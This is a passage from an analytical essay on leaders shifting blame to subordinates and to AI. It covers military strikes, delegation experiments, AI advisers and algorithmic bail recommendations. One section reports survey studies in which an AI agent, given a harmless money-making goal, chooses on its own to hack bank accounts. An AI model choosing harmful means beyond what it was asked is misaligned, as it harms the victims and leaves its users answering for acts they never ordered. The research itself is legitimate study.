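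Trump also told Fox that the mission had started before he arrived, and there was some truth in this. His press secretary said the military's planning dated to 7 November, according to PolitiFact, and Obama's officials had wanted to wait for a moonless night, which would not come until after the inauguration. But Colin Kahl, Vice President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that Obama had approved the raid. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *White House stands by Trump's first military raid, despite civilian, U.S. casualties* (2017) quotes him as saying that Obama's team had left the decision to Trump so that he could "run a deliberate process".

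The episode seems to have done Trump little harm beyond bad press and the anger of Owens's father, who refused to meet him and demanded an investigation. In March General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was responsible for the mission, without repeating or contradicting the president's account.

The boat strike of 2 September 2025 led to a more careful division of responsibility. US forces attacked a boat near Venezuela that the administration said was smuggling drugs. The first strike left two survivors, and a second killed them, bringing the death toll to 11. The Washington Post reported in late November that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had authorised killing the crew before the attack and that a senior officer had then ordered the second strike. Legal experts said the survivors posed no imminent threat and were not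 legitimate targets.

Over the next few days the administration settled on an account of who had made each decision. Trump said on 30 November that he would not have wanted a second strike and that Hegseth denied ordering one, according to Baird Maritime's *White House says admiral approved "lawful" second strike on boat from Venezuela*. The next day the White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes but that Bradley had ordered the second one, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025) reports. Washington Examiner's *Hegseth backs ‘hero’ admiral who ordered second strike* quotes Hegseth promising Bradley his "100% support" and standing by "the combat decisions he has made".

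On 2 December Hegseth spoke about both strikes. He had watched the first and said he had decided to be "the one to make the call" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Afterwards, he said, "I moved on to my next meeting", and he learned a couple of hours later that Bradley had made the second decision. He called that decision correct and within the admiral's authority. *Hegseth says he 'didn't stick around' after giving order for 1st boat* (Staples, 2025) gives the full statement. Hegseth thus took responsibility for the strike that few of his supporters questioned and attributed the disputed one to a subordinate, while insisting that nobody had done anything wrong.

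This may all have been accurate. *Navy admiral tells lawmakers there was no 'kill all' order from Hegseth* (Groves and Mascaro, 2025) reports that Bradley told lawmakers behind closed doors on 4 December that he had received no order to "kill them all". Adam Smith, a senior Democrat who heard him, said the order was basically to destroy the drugs and kill the 11 people on the boat. If Smith is right, Bradley had decided how to finish what Hegseth had already ordered. The lawmakers could not check, because they received neither the written orders nor recordings of the spoken ones. Bradley had protection of his own, because he had asked his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, for advice before the second strike, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). Someone whom a leader may later name as responsible has as much reason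 as the leader to get advice beforehand.

Several Democrats called for Hegseth to resign, but the Republicans who controlled the committees did not pursue him. McBride and Tiron (2025) report that Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, saw "no evidence of war crimes". The committee's senior Democrat told reporters he was "entirely dissatisfied", according to the Daily Herald. *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Finley, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general began to examine in May 2026 whether the boat strikes had followed the military's own targeting procedure. By August the campaign had killed more than 220 people, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that a Pentagon review of the 2025 attacks had counted no civilians among the dead. A government that admits no wrongful deaths has no blame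 to shift to an agent, and while it controls the evidence, denial is often easier than shifting blame.

### Does deflecting blame work?

Machiavelli advised that "princes should have anything blamable administered by others, favors by themselves". *If Trump took responsibility for coronavirus missteps*, a 2020 newspaper article, contrasts this advice with the approach of Governor Andrew Cuomo, who told New Yorkers "The buck stops on my desk" after closing their bars and schools. Crisis advisers usually recommend Cuomo's approach. Gunia (2011) noted in *The blame-taker's dilemma* that people often tell leaders to apologise after an organisation fails, but that there was little systematic evidence on what leaders should do.

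Comparing real leaders can't show whether accepting blame preserves public support, because leaders who accept blame differ from those who don't, and so do their crises. Kennedy's rise in the polls may have owed less to his candour than to the public's habit of supporting a president during an international crisis. In *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, Miller and Reeves (2021) instead used survey experiments in which an elected executive either accepted responsibility for a crisis or blamed others. They invented some scenarios and took others from real events. Accepting responsibility preserved more public support, apparently because people thought better of the executive as a leader. Miller and Reeves add that executives would do better still to avoid the crisis.

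A leader who deflects may well shed some blame for the event itself and still lose support, because people also judge what sort of leader points at a subordinate. Let *B* be the blame for the failure, *r* the share that the leader can shed by naming someone else, and *L* the support that the leader gains by looking like someone who takes responsibility. Accepting blame is the better choice when

*L* > *rB*.

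If *B* is 100 units and deflecting would remove 30, accepting blame is the better choice only if it gains the leader more than 30 units of support. Miller and Reeves's result suggests that it usually does.

Some leaders may still deflect blame because they misjudge the public. Others do so because they are thinking of a different audience. Hegseth's position depended on the president and on Republican senators, who had little wish to hear him admit fault. Accepting responsibility for the second strike was also legally dangerous, because former military lawyers had called it unlawful. If *K* is the expected harm to the leader from such an admission, the leader should accept blame only when *L* > *rB* + *K*. *K* is probably close to zero for a governor who mishandled a snowstorm, but it could include prison for a commander who may have killed shipwrecked men.

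The finding may not carry over well to security failures, because the cases Miller and Reeves cite are mostly domestic, such as the snow that paralysed Atlanta in 2014 and the lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. In a domestic crisis, reporters can often find out who decided what, and a governor who blames the wrong official is likely to be caught. Orders to use force are usually secret, so a false account may survive for years. Partisan loyalty and deference to the armed forces may also change what people think of a leader who says the generals wanted to use force. But voters seem to expect more personal responsibility from a commander-in-chief than from a mayor, which would make *L* larger.

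The experiments also start after the crisis. They compare two things an executive can say about it, but don't test whether delegating the decision would have left the executive better off. Kennedy and Bush each accepted responsibility, and each had an adviser whose mistakes others could point out. A leader who expects to say "I take full responsibility" after a failure could still want an AI adviser on record.

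### A general, a program and a vendor

People can answer back when a leader blames them. Tenet could write a memoir, and Bradley could have told Congress that Hegseth gave the order. Bradley instead told Congress that Hegseth had not, and no one else's word would have helped the secretary as much. Votel and Tenet went further and took responsibility themselves. A minister who blames software avoids the risk of hostile testimony but also gives up the chance of supportive testimony.

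However, the software may have kept records that contradict a leader's account. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeated this to the press. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that the equipment had worked and that the crew, under great stress, had misread it. Logs like these protect a minister only if they match the minister's account or if no one outside the ministry sees them.

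Blaming a person creates problems that blaming software avoids. A defence secretary has to keep working with admirals who saw how he treated one of their colleagues, which may be why Hegseth praised Bradley every time he named him. Criticising a program hurts nobody's morale, except perhaps that of the engineers who built it. But a president can dismiss a CIA director and keep the CIA, while a minister who says that the targeting software made a fatal mistake will face demands to switch it off. Admitting that a system is unreliable does more damage when the armed forces depend on it heavily.

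Ellis's point about opponents also applies to AI. Eisenhower's critics had their own reasons to attack John Foster Dulles, a politician whose views they disliked. An opposition party gains nothing by attacking a program, so it would rather use the minister's excuse as the accusation and say that the minister let a machine decide whom to kill.

The company that supplied the software is a better lightning rod because it has a name and a chief executive whom legislators can summon, and many voters already distrust technology companies. But it can defend itself much as a general can, and in some ways more freely. A serving officer who contradicts the defence secretary risks their career, whereas a company with many other customers may lose more by leaving an accusation unanswered than by disputing it. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon is evidence that a supplier will publicly defy a defence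 ministry, although that dispute was about terms of use, not a strike that had gone wrong. A company that depends mainly on defence contracts has more reason to keep quiet, and secrecy rules may also prevent any supplier from publishing the logs that would clear it.

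## Laboratory tests of blame-shifting to people and to machines, 2008 to 2026

Experiments can test whether people delegate more when they could be blamed, because researchers can run the same decision with and without the possibility of blame. In historical cases, we cannot tell whether a leader would have kept a decision if there had been nobody else to blame. Researchers can also replace a human agent with a machine that makes exactly as many mistakes, which a defence ministry cannot do. But the experiments are less realistic, since the participants were mostly students or paid online volunteers who divided small sums of money or read short stories about things going wrong.

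### An unfair split and someone else to choose it

Many later researchers built on the experiment in Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), which circulated as a working paper in 2008. The experiment used a variant of the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the others have to accept the division. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with a dictator, a possible agent and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each, which could be divided in only two ways. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair split gave the dictator and the agent 9 each and the receivers 1 each.

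The game had three steps:

1. The dictator chose a split or handed the choice to the agent.
2. An agent who received the choice had to make it, and could not refuse or pass it on.
3. The computer picked one receiver at random, who could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players, in any combination.

Receivers stated their deductions for every way the game could have gone before they knew what had happened. This let the experimenters compare how much the same receiver would deduct from a dictator who made the choice and from one who delegated it.

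Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a dictator who personally chose the unfair split. When the dictator delegated and the agent chose that split, receivers took only 1.31 points from the dictator, a blame discount of 69 per cent, and 3.96 from the agent. The dictator and the agent together lost about as much in both cases (5.02 and 5.27 points), so delegation shifted blame to the agent rather than reducing it.

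To test whether dictators delegated for this reason, Bartling and Fischbacher also ran the game without the third step, so that receivers could not punish anyone. In that version 17 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 56 per cent when receivers could punish. The agent had no special knowledge and earned the same as the dictator from either split, so the usual reasons for delegating were absent. This is the clearest evidence that some people delegate to avoid blame, although each percentage comes from only about 35 dictators.

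Delegating was also profitable. A dictator who chose the unfair split kept 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points on average, and one who chose the fair split kept 4.80. Since 40 per cent of agents chose the unfair split, a dictator who delegated could expect

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points.

Other students played ten rounds with changing partners. Receivers did not become harsher towards dictators who delegated, and dictators went from delegating 53 per cent of the time in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

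In another version, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. A die is closer to software than a person is, because it has no intentions and no money to lose. Receivers took 4.64 points from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 from those who left the choice to the die, or 36 per cent less. In this version the two players' combined losses also fell by about a quarter, so some of the blame disappeared. Delegating to the die reduced the dictator's punishment less than delegating to another person did.

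Bartling and Fischbacher explain these patterns with a measure of responsibility based on how much each player raised the probability of the unfair split. Suppose observers initially give the unfair split a 30 per cent chance, which rises to 40 per cent when the dictator delegates and to 100 per cent when the agent chooses it. The dictator has added 10 of the 70 percentage points and so bears a seventh of the responsibility. The measure assigns no responsibility to random events or to a player who lowers the probability. It explained 42 per cent of the variation in deductions, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of the players' intentions and 21 per cent for a measure of how unequal the outcome was.

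If observers judge commanders in the same way, they should assign no responsibility for a wrong strike to a commander who followed software that people believe makes fewer mistakes, because following it lowered the probability of such a strike. If people believe the software makes more mistakes, and regard it as they regard a die, observers should assign the commander all of the responsibility.

### Agents who had no real choice

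The agents in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, so receivers had good reason to blame them when they didn't. Regine Oexl removed that reason in an experiment that she ran for her doctoral thesis and later published with Z. J. Grossman. Her dictators could divide $20 equally or choose one of two unfair splits, which differed only in which receiver got $2 and which got nothing. A dictator who delegated left the agent only the two unfair splits, and everyone could see this.

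Receivers still took less from dictators who delegated than from those who chose an unfair split themselves. They took more from agents who had to pick which receiver would get nothing than from agents whose dictator had already picked. In a second version, the agent only pressed a button that made the computer pick, and receivers did not punish the agent significantly more for that. Dictators still earned most by delegating.

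This is a problem for Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which assigns no responsibility to an agent who cannot affect the chance of a fair split. It also suggests how an operator could become a moral crumple zone. An operator who must choose between two targets supplied by software, and has no authority to call off the strike, has about as much choice as Oexl's agents, who were still blamed.

Bartling and Fischbacher describe a similar result from Coffman (2011), who used a different game. The dictator could take money from an intermediary, who then had to share whatever was left with a recipient. Observers punished a dictator less for taking all $10 from the intermediary than for keeping $10 that the dictator could have given to the recipient directly, even though the recipient was equally poor in both cases.

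Hill objected that all these games measure blame indirectly. Players may not think it wrong to divide an experimenter's money unequally, and their deductions may express something other than blame. He therefore wrote short stories about legislators who delegate to administrative agencies, and asked readers directly how blameworthy each character was. Readers blamed the legislators significantly less when they had acted through an agency, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

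Observers can turn against a principal who seems to be using someone else to escape blame. *Shifting Blame?* (2018) reports an experiment in which receivers punished more when a spokesperson announced an unwelcome decision than when the decision-maker did. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while decision-makers were more likely to explain why the decision was necessary. Receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A minister who approves a strike and then sends a general to apologise for it could provoke the same reaction.

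### Machines as agents

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, fares rose noticeably at Lufthansa, its main domestic rival. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested this claim.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university each worked on ten visual logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The computer picked one puzzle at random, and a third person received a bonus if the answer that counted was right. For 76 participants, the agent was another person in the room. For the other 73, it was an algorithm that the experimenters had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did, so it offered no gain in accuracy.

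The person who stood to get the bonus could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4). They set separate amounts for success and failure, both with and without delegation. The average rewards were as follows.

| Agent on offer and result | Decider used own work | Decider delegated | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Human, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
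| Machine, success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |
| Machine, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |

The figures do not establish Feier and colleagues' conclusion that deciders successfully shifted blame to a machine but failed to shift it to a person. One difference is statistically significant and the other isn't, but that does not mean that the two differ significantly from each other. Feier and colleagues report no test of the gap between the two differences, 4.43 and 0.97, which is 3.46 units or about 35 cents. Their *p*-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.7 units for this gap and a *p*-value of about 0.2, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

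Another doubt is that people also gave somewhat more to deciders who had delegated to a machine and succeeded. Failure reduced a decider's reward by 15.25 units after using their own work (23.78 − 8.53) and by 14.04 units after delegating to the machine. By that measure, delegating reduced the penalty for failure by only 8 per cent, and most of the extra reward may reflect a general approval of using the machine.

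It is also odd that delegating to a person did not reduce blame here, when it reduced blame so much in Zurich. The most likely reason is that there was little blame to shift. Zurich's dictators made money at the receivers' expense, whereas a decider who got a puzzle wrong gained nothing, and on average people rewarded even those who failed. A mistaken air strike is like the puzzle in that the commander did not mean to harm civilians, but the consequences are so much worse that few observers would be as forgiving.

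### AI and human advisers compared

A minister who consults an AI adviser usually still makes the formal decision. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this arrangement. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice to be selfish or to share, written either by a person or by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what the advice was, whether a person or GPT-4 had written it, and what the decision-maker had done. Each of these evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took 3 points from the decision-maker.

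Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing someone who had kept everything without advice, 4.35 if a person had advised it and 4.33 if the AI had. Advice from either source therefore reduced punishment by about 20 per cent. This is much smaller than the 69 per cent reduction from handing the choice to another person, as one would expect because someone who takes advice still makes the decision, though the games also differ in other ways.

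Leib and colleagues found no difference between human and AI advice, which is stronger evidence than the apparent contrast in Feier and colleagues' results. Leib's study had more than four times as many people, and its estimate is precise enough to make a difference of more than about a third of a point unlikely.

Evaluators also imposed something like an override penalty. They spent 6.21 points punishing decision-makers who kept everything after a person had advised them to share, and 6.03 if the advice had come from the AI. These punishments were 15 and 11 per cent higher than when there was no advice. More surprisingly, evaluators were also a little harsher on people who ignored selfish advice and shared (2.24 points for human advice and 2.21 for AI) than on people who shared without advice (1.92).

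That small penalty should worry anyone who relies on commanders to reject bad recommendations, and the penalty for a mistake could be much larger in targeting. Advice to share is a moral reminder, whereas a targeting system that labels a building a barracks makes a factual claim. Observers may see a commander who ignores such a claim as negligent.

Two features of the experiment may have hidden a difference between human and AI advisers. Each evaluator judged both people who had followed human advice and people who had followed AI advice, and may have wanted to treat the two groups consistently. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, each person dealt with only one kind of agent, which is closer to how the public judges a single strike. Leib and colleagues also told evaluators that the AI worked somewhat like predictive text on a phone. People who have used the far more capable systems of 2026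 may think an AI's advice deserves more weight.

Evaluators rated how responsibility was divided when a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). Their ratings averaged 37.8 when the adviser was human and 35.7 when it was an AI. If anything, they assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser, but they did not punish the decision-maker any less as a result.

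### When the AI chooses the harmful means

In another arrangement, which AI agents have made common, a person sets a goal and the software works out how to reach it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American readers about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Readers rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

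| What happened | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The fall from 87 to 50 overstates any blame discount, because a user who orders a theft also intends one. More strikingly, users who asked for something harmless still received 50. Readers evidently held people partly responsible for what their software did, even when the software had also chosen the goal. A commander who asks for military targets and is given a hospital is in much the same position as the user who only asked for money.

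Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, readers rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. They had given 74 to an AI that made the same choice, so they blamed the machine less than the person. When the AI explicitly told the person to hack, the person's blame was still 87. Following a machine's instruction is apparently a poor excuse for knowingly doing wrong. Commanders who strike the wrong building usually do not know it is the wrong one, so the instruction may excuse them more.

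The user's blame also depended on how many other contributors the story mentioned. In one version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description alone cut the user's blame from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also reduced the user's blame but left the AI's largely unchanged. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI in two made no significant difference.

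Targeting systems such as Maven have many components and suppliers, so a leader might benefit from the number of contributors even if observers blamed none of them much. The effect seems to protect people who gave a vague or innocent instruction, which gives leaders a reason to keep their instructions vague.

Mentioning other contributors does not make the humans blameless, however. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found, in three studies with 1,153 participants, that people assigned a lot of blame to both the developers and the users of algorithms that made harmful decisions. Participants who thought a machine could deserve blame blamed the algorithm as much as the humans, and the others did not blame it. A simple explanation from the system did not change how much blame any party received. An openly discriminatory explanation increased the blame on developers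 and users but not on the machine. A ministry that publishes its software's reasoning after a bad strike may therefore do little to reduce the blame it receives, and may greatly increase it if the reasoning looks outrageous.

### Who inherits the machine's blame

Unlike readers of a story, a court cannot simply blame a machine, because a machine has no legal standing and cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the machine's share of the blame when someone else has to take it. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two stories of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice for a fake kidnapping and her husband paid without checking. In another, an AI system deleted a business's files. Jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user,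 the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

About 36 per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical verdicts on a story about a leaked manuscript (10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI) reassigned the AI's 15 per cent in very different ways.

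| What the juror did | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Increased everyone's share roughly in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Moved fault from the AI and the deployer to the others | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent increased the share of the victim, the user or both, instead of moving all of the AI's blame to the deployer. Many of these jurors had raised everyone's share in proportion. In 27 per cent of the 97 verdicts, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share.

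This is encouraging for a leader who plans to blame software, because even if an inquiry rules that software cannot be at fault, the blame may not return to the people who chose to deploy it. In a military case, some of it could fall on the operator or on the people in the building, though jurors would probably be less willing to blame families in a bombed compound than a man who paid a ransom without making a phone call. And most of the mock jurors never blamed the AI, so they had no blame to shift to anyone else.

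### Do deciders take advantage of it?

The experiments establish that observers shift blame from a principal to a human agent, sometimes even when the agent had no power. They also give good grounds for thinking that observers blame people less for following an AI adviser, at least for selfish choices. They do not show that a machine is a better scapegoat than a human. Studies of judges and soldiers who follow algorithms are closer to wartime decisions, but they too mostly concern observers. There is less evidence on whether decision-makers see the opportunity to shift blame and use it.

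The rise in delegation from 17 to 56 per cent in Zurich is the best evidence that people delegate to avoid blame. Oexl's results fit this theory less well. About as many of her dictators chose an unfair split themselves as delegated it, although delegating would have earned them more. Those who expected delegation to spare them more punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. She suggests that having someone else do the harm may feel wrong. Some of Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators seem to have felt the opposite, because they delegated even when nobody could punish them, perhaps to avoid feeling guilty about choosing the unfair split.

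Feier and colleagues found little sign that people delegated to machines to avoid blame. In their experiment, 56.2 per cent of participants delegated when the agent was an algorithm and 46.1 per cent when it was a person, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.28). Participants were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles, which is a reason the public would approve of. But an experiment would need roughly 380 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, five times as many as this one had. Participants also made the decision only once and could not learn how others would judge them, whereas ministers can learn this over their careers.

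Aschauer and colleagues (2023), cited by Leib and colleagues, found that experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. This fits the finding that evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers. A leader who fears blame may therefore prefer to have a general's opinion on record rather than an AI's, or may want both. That would make AI less attractive as an excuse wherever willing human advisers are available, as they are in defence ministries.

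Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that people who could lie for money were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI than when they did it themselves. They were also more dishonest when they set the AI a goal or chose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules. Leib and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, explain that a goal is ambiguous enough to serve as a justification. Someone can ask for high profits without asking for a lie. People evidently use machines to do things they would hesitate to do themselves, but they may be protecting their conscience rather than their reputation.

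Experimenters could separate the two by repeating the Zurich comparison with an AI as accurate as the decider, to see whether more people delegate to it when others can punish them. None of these experiments with AI made that comparison. Experiments have therefore found that people delegate to other people to escape blame, but the claim that they delegate to AI for the same reason is still an inference from that finding.

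## Who is blamed when judges and soldiers follow an algorithm, 2019 to 2026

American judges often see a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend before they set bail or pass sentence. The judge still makes the decision, much as a minister does after hearing from an AI adviser, and a mistake can become a public scandal if someone the judge released goes on to kill. Courts were therefore a natural place to test whether following an algorithm protects an official from blame. Researchers have since asked similar questions about soldiers.

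### The judge's safer choice

The legal scholar Harry Surden explained why a judge might be afraid to disagree with risk-scoring software. If the judge releases a defendant with a high risk score who then commits a crime, critics can cite a seemingly precise number that the judge overrode. Adopting the recommendation is safer, Surden wrote, because the judge "can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification". Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote this passage and list his three objections: the scores look more exact than they are, accountability shifts from the judge to the system, and it shifts from the public sector to the private one when a company owns the software.

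Surden's argument combines a blame discount with an override penalty. Let *B* again be the blame for a failure after deciding alone, *d* the blame discount, and *v* the override penalty as a share of *B*. A judge with a recommendation on record can no longer decide alone. If the decision goes wrong, they bear (1 − *d*)*B* after following the software and (1 + *v*)*B* after overriding it. When both choices are equally likely to go wrong, the advantage of following is

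(1 + *v*)*B* − (1 − *d*)*B* = (*d* + *v*)*B*.

A judge who expects no protection from the software (*d* = 0) may therefore still follow it for fear of the penalty.

### What Kentucky's judges did

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a 2011 change in Kentucky's bail rules to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. The officer could also mention a risk level, based on a checklist that mostly covered criminal history. A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

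In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges, this one should have changed nothing, since they could already hear the risk level. Albright's alternative is that it made mistakes cheaper for them. In her model, judges worry about two outcomes. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is back under arrest before trial, and *M* the criticism the judge expects if that happens. Let *j* be the chance that a defendant who has to pay stays in jail instead, and *J* what that costs the judge. The judge demands money when

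*mM* > *jJ*.

Suppose *m* is 20 per cent, *M* is 50 units, *j* is 40 per cent and *J* is 20 units. The judge demands money because *mM* is 10, which is more than *jJ*, which is 8. If the judge expects 30 per cent less criticism because of the recommendation, *mM* falls to 7 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk defendants whom the recommendation did not cover. Part of that rise may have come from judges having more information, because the law also required officers to report the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, based on decisions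 at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. After allowing for the cases in which they had not used it, she concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

She also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges didn't need a score to see that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

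Albright attributes the change to the legislature's recommendation letting judges blame someone else. She supports this with anecdotes. Judges in New York City, for example, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a defendant with low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

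Albright's data don't measure blame, however, and other explanations fit them too. Judges may have wanted to obey the law, taken its cut-off as a sign of what other people consider reasonable, or found it tiresome to give a reason for each override. Albright claims only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability. On the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where she works, she writes more loosely of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could also refer to a judge's time.

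The effect doesn't seem to depend on advanced software, and a paper worksheet can apparently produce much of it. Albright cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines, which found that judges' sentences moved with the recommended ones even when the guideline score contained an arithmetic error. This is what one would expect if officials want a protocol they can blame.

Kentucky's judges could avoid blame more easily than most ministers could. Elected legislators had written the recommendation into law, so a judge who followed it could blame a separate and more powerful body. A minister who follows software that their own ministry chose has no such body to blame. An officer whose superiors ordered everyone to use the software is closer to the judges' position.

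Before the law, judges risked criticism mainly for leniency, because a released defendant's crime is visible but no one can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved. The recommendation offset that pressure to detain. By the same reasoning, software that advises against a strike could give a commander cover for holding fire, and fear of blame would then make the commander more cautious about killing.

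### Whether the public excuses the judge

Ozer and colleagues tested whether people blame judges less for following an algorithm. In every version of the case that participants read, a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advised the judge, who either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

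The first study pooled two representative American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Readers blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale, or 0.8 of a point. Disagreeing with it also drew more blame than deciding alone, by about 6 per cent. In the terms used above, *dB* is −9 and *vB* is 6, so (*d* + *v*)*B* is −3. Following the algorithm drew, if anything, slightly more blame than overriding it, though the difference was not significant.

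Readers blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they did not blame the judge any less. It also made no difference whether the advice came from software, a probation officer or both. None of the versions in this experiment affected how likely readers were to vote for the judge.

These effects are small, and Ozer and colleagues warn against making much of them. Their second study, with 1,423 people, compared only a judge who decided alone, one who agreed with the algorithm and one who disagreed. Blame was again slightly higher for the two judges who used the algorithm than for the one who decided alone, but neither difference was significant. The safest reading is that following the algorithm made little difference to blame. Even that undercuts the expectation of Surden's judge that following it would reduce blame.

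The second study found something like an override penalty among some readers. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, readers with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those with the least. Most readers did not trust experts enough to blame an overriding judge more than one who had decided alone. But a defence minister has to face generals, civil servants and committee members, who probably trust expert assessments more than the average voter does.

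Agreeing with the algorithm may not have reduced blame because people thought the judge had handed over too much of the decision. After reading the story, people said whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Those who read about a judge agreeing with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said this assigned more blame. One reader said of judges, "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounted for about 66 per cent of the effect that agreeing had on blame.

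That percentage is two-thirds of an effect that was not itself significant, and amounts to only about 0.15 of a point on the ten-point scale. Readers also gave their views on abdication after learning that the pedestrian had died, so some may have decided that the judge was to blame and then looked for a reason. Ozer and colleagues call the evidence for the abdication explanation "not overly robust".

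The studies have other limits. The versions with and without advice were worded somewhat differently, which could have affected the ratings. Only 40 per cent of the people recruited for the second study passed its attention check. Every story was about a wrongful release, so the results may not hold for a judge who jails someone unnecessarily.

The results also differ from those of the laboratory game in which following an AI's selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth. Unlike players in that game, judges have a duty to exercise independent judgment. A minister who approves an air strike has the same duty, so the results for judges are probably the better guide to how a minister would be blamed.

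### Acting on a mistaken belief about blame

Albright's judges behaved as if a recommendation protected them from blame, while the readers in Ozer and colleagues' experiments did not blame a judge any less for following one. Both findings can be correct, because officials act on the blame they expect. A minister who counts on a blame discount of 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, expects 3 fewer units of blame from following software that is no more accurate than their own judgment. If the discount is really −10 per cent, following the software adds 1 unit of blame, but the minister will keep following it until something corrects the belief.

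Experience may not correct an official's belief that following the software protects them from blame. Most officials go through few public disasters, and one who followed the software and was still heavily blamed can't tell how much worse the blame might have been otherwise. An official with no strong view of the case also gives up little by following the advice, so even a slim chance of protection may be enough reason to follow it.

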